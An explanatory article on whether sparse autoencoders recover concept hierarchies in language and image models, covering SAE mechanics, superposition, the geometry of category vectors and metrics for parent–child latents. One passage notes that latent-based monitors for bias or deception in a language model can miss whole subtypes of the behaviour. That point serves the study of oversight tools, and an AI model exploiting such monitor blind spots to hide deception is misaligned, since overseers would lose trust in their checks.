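# Whether sparse autoencoders recover concept hierarchies such as golden retriever, dog and animal

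## Concept hierarchies and sparse autoencoders: the background

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or an image encoder. It represents each snapshot of that activity using only a few of its thousands or millions of units, which are called latents. Ideally, each latent stands for a single concept that a person could name.

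But concepts form hierarchies. Every golden retriever is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Given a photograph of a golden retriever, or a sentence about one, should an SAE have three active latents (animal, dog and golden retriever), and does it in practice?

Separate latents for golden retriever, dog and animal would be useful in practice. Someone who wants to find every input about dogs could look at one latent, but if only the breed latents fire, they need a complete list of breeds. A dog latent would also help with steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning a latent up or down. Without a working one, the user has to find and adjust dozens of narrower latents. Both uses assume that the underlying model represents the three levels separately, which somebody has to check.

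The evidence on whether SAEs recover concept hierarchies is mixed. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE on image encoders. In a standard SAE, about a third of the latents fell into a broadly sensible hierarchy. But in most of the designs the hierarchy was largely limited to two levels, and the general latent's activity often did not track that of the specific ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report more encouraging results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, and on average the two largest sizes recovered general and specific concepts best.

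### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word), while an image encoder can summarise a whole picture in a single vector. The vectors in the two models that Peng and colleagues studied contain 3,072 and 4,096 numbers.

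The obvious way to read such a vector is one number at a time, with one neuron for dogs and another for the colour red. This rarely works, because many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers therefore usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that is, to a particular mixture of all the neurons. This is the linear representation hypothesis. For the photograph of the golden retriever it would mean

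$$a \approx z_{\text{animal}}\,d_{\text{animal}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,d_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{golden}}\,d_{\text{golden}} + \dots$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, each $d$ is a fixed direction, and each $z$ is the strength of that concept in this input. The dots stand for the grass, the sunlight and whatever else is in the picture. A true feature is a direction that the model itself uses in this way, whereas a latent is what an SAE learns.

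It is unsettled how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which says that all of a network's features are directions, from a weak version, which says that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence that other concepts or other models work the same way. The claim that a model has a direction for "dog" is therefore only a reasonable starting assumption.

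### More concepts than dimensions

A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with 4,096 dimensions has far fewer of them than there are concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature looks like a 31% activation of each neighbour. A network can tolerate this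 interference if few features are active at once, because a non-linear step can then filter out the weak signals.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ out of $m$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to read off each feature with a weighted sum. Because $m$ enters only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The $k^2$ factor is nearly unavoidable with linear decoding, but about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice if any decoding method is allowed. Hierarchies make the problem a little harder because a golden retriever activates three features (golden retriever, dog and animal), while in a flat list of breeds it would activate only one.

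Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. If it is true, we would expect to see neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### What an SAE computes

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, then it should be possible to learn the set from examples. An SAE attempts this in two steps. An encoder decides which latents fire and how strongly, and a decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the input:

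$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f$ holds one number per latent, and a latent is active when its number is above zero. The non-linearity $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern that one latent responds to, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets.

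A latent's encoder pattern and decoder direction need not match, and often should not. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy" features whose directions overlap. A "cat" detector still works perfectly as long as it is perpendicular to the "happy" direction. Because the encoder and decoder can differ, an SAE latent can add a pure "dog" direction whenever it fires, yet fire on only some dogs.

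Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalizes using too many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Some designs add a third term to revive latents that have stopped activating.

An SAE's width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser code. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with a width of 16 million on GPT-4. A more typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so fewer than 0.4% of its latents are active on an average token.

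SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- An L1 SAE pays a penalty proportional to the sum of its activations, which drives most of them to zero and also shrinks the ones that survive.
- A TopK SAE, the kind Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so that $k$ sets L0 directly.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a plain one.
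- A JumpReLU SAE, the design of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes everything below it, and pays a penalty on L0 itself.

All four schemes penalize or limit active latents, and nothing in the loss refers to concepts. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a latent for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it. Hierarchies run into a milder form of this problem. Representing a golden retriever with separate latents for golden retriever, dog and animal takes three active latents, while a single latent pointing along the sum of the three directions takes one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) identifies the need for these extra active latents as a possible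 reason for feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive because a specific one has taken over its direction. Matryoshka SAEs, which require nested parts of the code to reconstruct the input on their own, are one attempt to counter this pressure.

### Parents, children and siblings

Most of this work defines a hierarchy by logical implication. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call one feature the parent and another the child if the parent is active every time the child is. "Golden retriever" implies "dog", and "dog" implies "animal", but the reverse implications don't hold. "Dog" is therefore both a child of "animal" and a parent of "golden retriever". "Golden retriever" and "poodle" are siblings because they have the same parent. They also exclude each other in a single dog, although a photograph of two dogs can contain both.

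The definition also applies to concepts that aren't natural kinds. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" is a child of a feature for "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues built their experiments on first letters, where the correct label is always clear.

The is-a relation is easy to confuse with part-whole relations and with co-occurrence. A tail is part of a dog, not a kind of dog, and a photograph of a tail may well show a cat's. A leash is neither a part nor a kind of dog, but it often appears with one. If 90 out of 100 photographs of leashes also contain a dog, a "dog" latent would be active on most of them, and a method that looks only at which latents fire together could easily classify "leash" as a kind of dog. Every golden retriever is a dog, without exception, but latents are noisy, so an imperfectly learned is-a relation can look identical to a 90%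 association in measured data.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a concept hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues use a wider notion, in which "tennis racket" belongs under "tennis" as a more specific aspect of it, and the child need only typically imply the parent. Peng and colleagues tested hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. Only the species form an is-a hierarchy in the everyday sense, since a city, for example, is part of a country and not a kind of country. Models may also represent is-a and part-whole relations differently. Among the results that Lee and colleagues collect, one study found is-a relations represented linearly in the final layer of Llama 3 8B, while another looked for part-whole relations in Llama 2 7B and did not observe them. The studies used different models and methods, so this is weak evidence at best.

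### Testing a "dog" latent

To find out whether a latent really detects dogs, one needs labelled examples and something to compare it with. The standard comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train with labels on the same activation vectors. It learns one direction and a threshold, and answers "dog" when the activation vector reaches far enough along that direction. If a probe finds the dogs and no latent does, then the information was in the activations and the SAE failed to isolate it. (A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Whether the model uses it is another matter.)

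Three scores summarise how well a detector performs. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 photographs show a dog, and the latent fires on 160 photographs, 150 of dogs and 10 of wolves.

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 150 out of 160, or 0.94.
- Recall is the share of dogs that the latent catches: 150 out of 200, or 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Here it comes to 0.83.

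Accuracy would be a poor guide. The latent gets 940 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 94%, but a detector that never fired would score 80%, and it would score even higher for a rarer concept. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on synthetic activations with known true features. The probes' average accuracy was 0.9998, but their average F1 was 0.974. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88 on the same data. A higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision, so changing the sparsity does not simply close the gap.

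F1 does not depend on which dogs a latent misses, and for hierarchies this is the important limitation. The example latent misses 50 dogs. If those are 50 assorted dogs in bad light, the latent is a slightly weak dog detector. But if the collection contains 40 golden retrievers and all 40 are among the misses, the latent detects something like "dog, unless it is a golden retriever", with the same precision, recall and F1.

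Chanin and colleagues found a real latent much like this in the Gemma SAE with an L0 of 59. It appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", where a latent for that particular word fires instead. The usual way of naming latents would not have exposed this gap. People, or language models standing in for them, describe what the inputs on which a latent fires have in common, but they do not see the inputs on which it should have fired and did not. Automated scoring can share this weakness. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" still received a high score.

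In a photo collection, this failure would mean missing some golden retrievers. Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about people who use latents to monitor a language model for bias or deception, because they could miss a whole subtype of the behaviour.

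## How models themselves represent categories and subcategories

An SAE can recover only a hierarchy that the model contains. If a language model has no "dog" direction apart from its directions for the breeds, the lack of a dog latent is not an error in the SAE. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived how directions for categories and their subcategories should be related, and tested the prediction on two language models. They concluded that the vector for a subcategory is the vector for its parent category plus a refinement perpendicular to the parent's vector.

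### A parent plus a refinement

The argument concerns the last step of a language model, which scores the possible next tokens. The model represents the text so far as one vector, $\ell$, and stores an output vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. The dot product $\ell \cdot g(y)$ is the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. A category such as "animal" is a set of tokens, and "dog" is a child of "animal" because every dog token is also an animal token.

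What should count as the vector for "animal"? Park and colleagues require that adding it to $\ell$ makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. (A vector that also favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".) Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. All the other words must share a value too, and a shift of the origin sets that value to zero. With a suitable choice of length, the vector $\bar\ell_w$ for a category $w$ satisfies

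$$\bar\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \lVert \bar\ell_w \rVert^2 \ \text{ if } y \text{ belongs to } w, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

On this definition "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". The orthogonality condition follows for any parent $w$ and child $z$:

$$\bar\ell_w \cdot (\bar\ell_z - \bar\ell_w) = 0$$

For example, the difference between the "dog" and "animal" vectors has one dot product with all dog words, another with all other animal words, and zero with everything else. It therefore represents the contrast between dogs and other animals. Adding the "animal" vector must not change that contrast, so the "animal" vector has to be perpendicular to the difference.

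This last step depends on a change of coordinates. Park and colleagues first whitened the output vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that they varied equally in every direction across the vocabulary. When they skipped the whitening in Gemma-2B, the right angles disappeared.

Applied at each level, the condition splits a golden retriever into three parts:

$$\bar\ell_{\text{golden}} = \bar\ell_{\text{animal}} + (\bar\ell_{\text{dog}} - \bar\ell_{\text{animal}}) + (\bar\ell_{\text{golden}} - \bar\ell_{\text{dog}})$$

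Any three vectors satisfy this equation, since the terms cancel. What the theory adds is that the three parts are mutually perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the squared lengths are 4, 2 and 1, and that each breed is a single token. Adding each part to $\ell$ would then change the logits of four words as follows:

| Part added | golden retriever | poodle | cat | oak |
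|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| dog minus animal | +2 | +2 | −4 | 0 |
| golden retriever minus dog | +1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | +7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "animal" part raises the scores of all animals equally. The "dog" part raises the scores of dogs and lowers those of other animals, and the "golden retriever" part raises the scores of golden retrievers and lowers those of other dogs.

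"The dog direction" can therefore mean either the full vector for "dog", which already contains the "animal" part, or only the refinement that "dog" adds to it. With these lengths, the cosine between the full vectors is 0.82 for "dog" and "animal" and 0.93 for "dog" and "golden retriever". Park and colleagues point out that the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap strongly and may be hard for an SAE to disentangle, whereas the refinements would separate cleanly. Some SAE architectures build on this geometry.

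The vectors for sibling categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex if the categories exclude each other and the model can produce any mixture of probabilities over them. A simplex is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird. If the three vectors lay on one line, any movement along it that made fish more likely would also change those odds. The "animal" vector is perpendicular to the triangle.

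### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by the is-a relation. Park and colleagues took the 593 noun and 364 verb WordNet categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, scaled so that members should score 1 and other words 0. Held-out members averaged close to 1, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members also dropped to about 0.

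The refinements were also nearly perpendicular to their parents, with cosines close to 0 across the hierarchy. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

Park and colleagues then added the contrast between "plant" and "animal" to the context vector. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the difference between mammal and reptile words by an average of only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual pairs of words did shift noticeably, in both directions. The experiment is also less of an independent test than it sounds, because a logit at the final layer is just a dot product, which measures the same geometry in different units.

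*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the work, argues that none of these findings is specific to real categories. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and whitening pushes word vectors further towards right angles. The critique reports similar right angles and simplices when the same analysis is applied to emotions, nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine") and untrained output vectors.

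Nested groups of words can produce right angles between vectors regardless of what the words mean. If all word vectors are equally long and mutually perpendicular, every member of a group has the same dot product with the group's average. The average of any subgroup also has this dot product with the group's average, as does the group's average itself. The difference between the two averages is therefore perpendicular to the group's average.

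Park replied that the critique's plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle. Park and colleagues also added controls in a revised version of the paper. When they replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines moved well away from 0, so high dimension alone can't explain the right angles. Shuffled words still gave right angles, as expected from the argument about averages. To remove that effect, they drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled words but remained for the real ones.

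That control addresses the concern about orthogonality well, but the simplices have no comparable control. Almost any handful of vectors in a high-dimensional space forms a simplex, so finding one is very little evidence about how a model represents sibling concepts.

### Right angles from word statistics

Even real right angles may have a mundane origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They measure this with

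$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. The value is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts. In English Wikipedia it fell roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy, by a factor of about 3.4 per step in the fitted curve.

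The leading eigenvectors of this matrix approximately determine older word embeddings such as word2vec, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In a simple example tree, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If $M$ depends only on distance in the tree, swapping two sibling branches leaves $M$ unchanged. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one either depends only on depth or contrasts the branches below a single node. Nava and Wyart proved that the broader contrasts have larger eigenvalues, so plant against animal comes before flower against tree and bird against fish.

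They tested the prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors, the leading directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling. Whitening made little difference here.

They then built artificial vectors from the fitted decay curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them, including the separate 70% samples. The refinements were again nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to their parents, and again this did not hold for random parents. The control that answered the earlier critique therefore cannot distinguish a model that computes with categories from one that has only learned which words occur together.

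This makes finding an "animal" direction weaker evidence that the model uses it as a category, although the directions are still real and an SAE could still find them. The theory is also limited because it excludes words with several meanings and describes word2vec rather than the training of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### Longer names and middle layers

Park and colleagues' method handles only single tokens, so it can't be applied to a two-word name like "golden retriever". It also works only at the final layer, while researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five kinds of hierarchy: locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics.

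Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE) starts from a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of". It takes the activation vector for "Tokyo" at one layer and the vector for its parent, "Japan", at a later one. LHE approximates the model's complicated computation between the two layers with a linear map, averaged over eight examples. Running that map backwards from the parent's vector gives a direction in the earlier layer for "part of Japan".

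The researchers scored these directions on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is how often the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector. To test causality, they subtracted the old parent's direction, added a new one, and checked whether the model now rated the new parent as more likely than the old. They kept only facts the model already knew, and tested on branches they had not used to fit the map. For example, they fitted the map for locations on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa.

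On Llama 3.1 8B, LHE had an accuracy of 0.75 and a causality of 0.56, averaged over the five domains, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 for a linear classifier trained on labelled children. With shuffled parent labels, accuracy fell to 0.007, and random directions of the same size almost never changed the answer. The causality score is lenient because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test with a full list of answer choices, the new parent came first in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit.

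For organisms, the domain closest to the golden retriever example, accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.90 in all four models, but causality ranged from 0.65 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.12 in Qwen3 14B. This means one can identify an animal's parent category quite reliably from Qwen3 14B's internal representations, but changing the direction that carries the category has little effect on the output. The results were also sometimes inconsistent across levels of the hierarchy. For "dolphin" in Llama 3.1 8B, LHE correctly identified Cetacea (whales and dolphins) as the direct parent, but gave "fish" instead of "mammal" one level up.

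Sakata and colleagues tested whether changing a concept's parent also changes its grandparent. They edited only the direct parent, then asked the model about the higher levels. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave its region (Eastern Asia) and continent (Asia) unchanged, while moving it to France should change both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the higher levels remained unchanged in 85% of the location edits where they should have. Where all three levels should have changed, the success rates were 30% for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent.

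The order of those last three figures is odd. If the model derived the continent from the country, the country should have changed at least as often as the continent. Instead, many edits apparently moved a city to Europe without moving it to the intended country. This may be because the direction for "part of France" already contains a component for Europe, much as the full "dog" vector contains "animal". Sakata and colleagues do not claim that an edit propagates up the hierarchy one level at a time.

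They also found that the directions that change the output differ between domains. Using one map for all five domains reduced causality in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.56 to 0.36, while accuracy fell only from 0.75 to 0.66. Within each domain, the best results needed about 150 to 250 dimensions, so no single direction represents "being a parent".

The main reason these results may not apply to SAEs is that each prompt asked for the parent category and included five worked examples. The results show that a model can represent a dolphin's category when the task requires it. But SAEs usually learn from ordinary text, where processing a sentence about a dolphin may not require the model to represent "mammal".

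### Attributes instead of categories

A model might also represent no categories at all. For example, the first half of a network that draws animals on request could summarise each request in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the second half could draw whatever those numbers describe. Nothing in the second half would stand for "giraffe" or "animal". Given numbers that describe a unicorn, it would draw one, even if the word "unicorn" never appeared in the network's training data.

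An SAE trained on the second half would probably still learn a giraffe latent. Each kind of animal is rare and has its own combination of numbers, so one latent per animal gives a very sparse code. A wider SAE might add a latent for "fat giraffe". But furriness and size have some value for every animal, so a sparsity penalty discourages latents for them. The SAE would then learn a set of species latents that reflects the training data and leaves out the variables the network computes with, and a hierarchy built from those latents would be equally misleading.

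A dictionary can include latents for both animals and attributes. With 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, it needs 1,050 latents, and a small pink elephant activates "elephant", "small" and "pink". This works if the model adds a separate "elephant" vector to the attribute vectors, because a small pink rabbit then has a different vector from a small pink elephant.

But in the drawing network, the attributes already make up the whole elephant vector. If the "elephant" latent reconstructs that vector, the attribute latents have nothing to add. If the "elephant" latent and the attribute latents all fire at full strength, the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be. The dictionary can contain both sets of latents, but their activations cannot both match the values the network uses. So the reply succeeds only for models that store labels separately from attributes, and whether models do this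 is in dispute.

A better defence of attribute latents is that language models handle many subjects besides animals. Most text has nothing to do with tail length, so even an attribute that applies to every animal is rarely active overall. An SAE of limited width also has to cover all the other subjects, and 50 attribute latents leave more room for them than 1,000 species latents. Whether attribute or species latents work better depends on the SAE's width and on how much of the data is about animals.

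There is good evidence that language models represent attributes. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used pairs of opposites to build 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the positions of 360 words on these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

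The axes overlap considerably. If they were perpendicular, any three directions would account for about 9% of their variance, but the top three accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. Pushing a word along one axis also changed how the model rated it on others, in proportion to the cosine between the axes. The attributes are therefore neither sparse nor independent, which makes them poorly suited to an SAE. The study doesn't show that they replace categories, since a model could store "soft" and "furry" alongside a separate representation of "rabbit".

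Park and colleagues' results weakly favour separate categories. If "animal" were just a bundle of typical attributes, a dog should score higher on it than a sponge, but their theory gives all animals the same score. Held-out words averaged close to the predicted value, with some scatter. But these are output vectors, where a model has to distinguish "giraffe" from every other word in order to produce it. The drawing network's problem arises in the middle layers, so Sakata and colleagues' edits are more relevant evidence. Those edits changed the model's answers about categories, but editing a direction that combines several attributes might have the same effect. Distinguishing the two accounts would require removing the attribute directions from a middle layer and checking whether an "animal" direction remains and still affects the output.

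## The constraints that a recovered hierarchy must satisfy

When a model has separate directions for animal, dog and golden retriever, an SAE preserves this hierarchy only if its latents fire in the right combinations. Activation implication requires a parent latent to be active whenever one of its children is, so any photograph that activates the golden retriever latent should also activate the dog latent. Mutual exclusion requires that at most one of a parent's children be active at a time, so the golden retriever and poodle latents should not fire together.

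*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a hierarchy as set inclusion. Every input that activates the child should also activate the parent, and under mutual exclusion no input should activate two siblings. Real latents are noisy, so researchers measure how often each constraint holds.

### A worked example

Imagine 100 photographs, each showing at most one animal, and four latents that respond as follows:

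| Photographs | Content | animal | dog | golden retriever | poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no animal | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | an animal other than a dog | yes | – | – | – |
| 12 | a dog of another breed | yes | yes | – | – |
| 9 | a golden retriever | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 7 | a poodle | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 1 | a golden retriever | yes | – | yes | – |
| 1 | a golden retriever | yes | yes | yes | yes |

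The sixth row violates implication, because the golden retriever latent fires without the dog latent. The last row violates exclusion.

The implication score is a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active}) = \frac{\text{inputs on which both fire}}{\text{inputs on which the child fires}}$$

The golden retriever latent fires on 11 photographs and the dog latent fires on 10 of those, so the score is 0.91. The dog latent fires on all 8 of the poodle latent's photographs, and the animal latent fires on all 29 of the dog latent's, so both pairs score 1. One can tell the parent from the child because the score is lower in the reverse direction. The golden retriever latent fires on only 10 of the dog latent's 29 photographs, a score of 0.34.

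For exclusion, the equivalent measure is the rate at which one sibling fires given that the other does. The two breed latents fire together on one input, which is 1 of the 11 inputs on which the golden retriever latent fires (0.09) and 1 of the 8 on which the poodle latent fires (0.13). The Jaccard index combines these into one number for the pair by dividing the inputs on which both fire by the inputs on which at least one does, which here gives 1/18, or 0.06. When one sibling is much rarer than the other, the index can be low even if the rare one always overlaps with the common one. If a latent for a rare breed fires on five photographs, and a golden retriever latent fires on the same five and 495 others, the Jaccard index is only 0.01, although the rare latent never fires without the other.

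A low rate is also weak evidence of exclusion, because two rare latents seldom coincide even when they are independent. If the breed latents fired independently on 11% and 8% of the 100 photographs, they would coincide on about 0.9 of them, and the table has 1. It is better to compare them within the 29 photographs that activate the dog latent, where independent firing would produce about 2.8 coincidences. The sibling latents therefore do seem to fire together less often than they would if independent, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

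Both constraints are older than SAEs. Deng, Ding and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, built them into an image classifier, so it could not label something a husky without also labeling it a dog, or label it both a dog and a cat. If the labels form a tree and all siblings exclude each other, only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ labels are legal. With four labels, 5 of the 16 combinations are legal, and these are the first five rows of the table.

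Each constraint is easy to satisfy on its own. A latent that fires on every photograph qualifies as a parent of every other latent, because it is active whenever they are. An SAE that used only one latent per photograph would never violate exclusion, but a parent would never be active at the same time as its child.

### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues drew on earlier work on taxonomies and semantic networks to propose a longer list of requirements. Three concern what the latents mean, and four concern how they fire.

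The requirement of interpretability is that each latent stands for something a person could recognise. As a stand-in for human judgement, Grandien and colleagues use an existing measure, the monosemanticity score:

$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)}$$

Here $\tilde a_f(x)$ is the rescaled activation, from 0 to 1, of latent $f$ on image $x$; $e(x)$ is an image encoder's vector for the image; and sim is cosine similarity. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs where both images strongly activate the latent.

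Hierarchical abstractness means that the child is more specific than the parent. Photographs of dogs vary more than photographs of golden retrievers, so a parent should have a lower monosemanticity score than its child. A pair scores 1 if this is true and 0 if not. But an incoherent latent also has a low monosemanticity score, so the measure can't distinguish a child that responds to unrelated images from a very general concept.

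Sibling similarity requires that a parent's children resemble one another. For each child, Grandien and colleagues average the vectors of the 20 images that activate it most, weighted by activation. The score is the mean cosine similarity between these averages over all pairs of siblings. Duplicates of a single poodle latent would also score high, so they compute the Jaccard index between siblings as well and treat a value above 0.5 as a sign of possible redundancy.

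The measures of meaning were tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a known hierarchy, using the labels in place of latents. The abstractness score was 0.94, so the parent was nearly always less specific than its child. Sibling similarity was 0.86.

The other four requirements use the activations $a_p$ of a parent and $a_c$ of a child:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Activation implication | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ |
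| Activation dominance | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0 \text{ and } a_c > 0)$ |
| Frequent refinement | $P(\text{at least one child active} \mid a_p > 0)$ |
| Conditional correlation | Spearman correlation between $a_p$ and the largest $a_c$, over inputs with at least one active child |

Frequent refinement means that an active parent usually has an active child. In the example, at least one breed latent fires on 17 of the 29 photographs that activate the dog latent, a score of 0.59. The other 12 show breeds for which the SAE has no latent, so a score below 1 isn't necessarily a fault. Grandien and colleagues accept this, and Deng and colleagues' classifier also allowed for dogs of no known breed.

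Activation dominance and conditional correlation depend on how strongly the latents fire. Suppose that on five photographs the golden retriever latent has activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the dog latent has 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Implication is perfect because both latents always fire, but dominance is 0.6 and the correlation is −1. This is soft absorption, in which the parent weakens as the child strengthens, and it does not lower the implication score. Now suppose the dog latent has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while the golden retriever latent has 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is +1 but dominance is 0, so a pair can get the highest possible score on one measure and the lowest on the other.

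Of the two, dominance is harder to justify. Grandien and colleagues reason that evidence for a tennis serve is also evidence for tennis, so the parent should be at least as strong as the child. They expect this to hold only on average, since a single image can clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash. But Park and colleagues' theory implies that a model builds the vector for "dog" by adding a perpendicular refinement to the "animal" vector, and the refinement can be the longer of the two. If it is, an SAE that recovered both parts exactly, with decoder directions of equal length, would fail on dominance.

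Grandien and colleagues assume no particular dependence between siblings, so mutual exclusion is not among the seven requirements. Their refinement score therefore treats one active child the same as five, and their correlation uses only the strongest child. They also allow a concept to have several parents.

### When the hierarchy comes from the latents themselves

For most kinds of SAE, Grandien and colleagues have no list of parents and children to start from. They infer the links from activity, with a weighted version of implication:

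$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}$$

The researchers link a child latent to a parent latent if at least 0.9 of the child's total activation occurs when the parent is also active. Strong activations of the child therefore count for more than weak ones. Suppose the golden retriever latent fires at strength 1 on ten photographs with the dog latent, and at strength 5 on one photograph without it. The value is 10/15, or 0.67, whereas counting each photograph equally would give 10/11, or 0.91. The researchers then prune noisy latents and remove redundant links, such as one from animal to golden retriever when dog already connects them.

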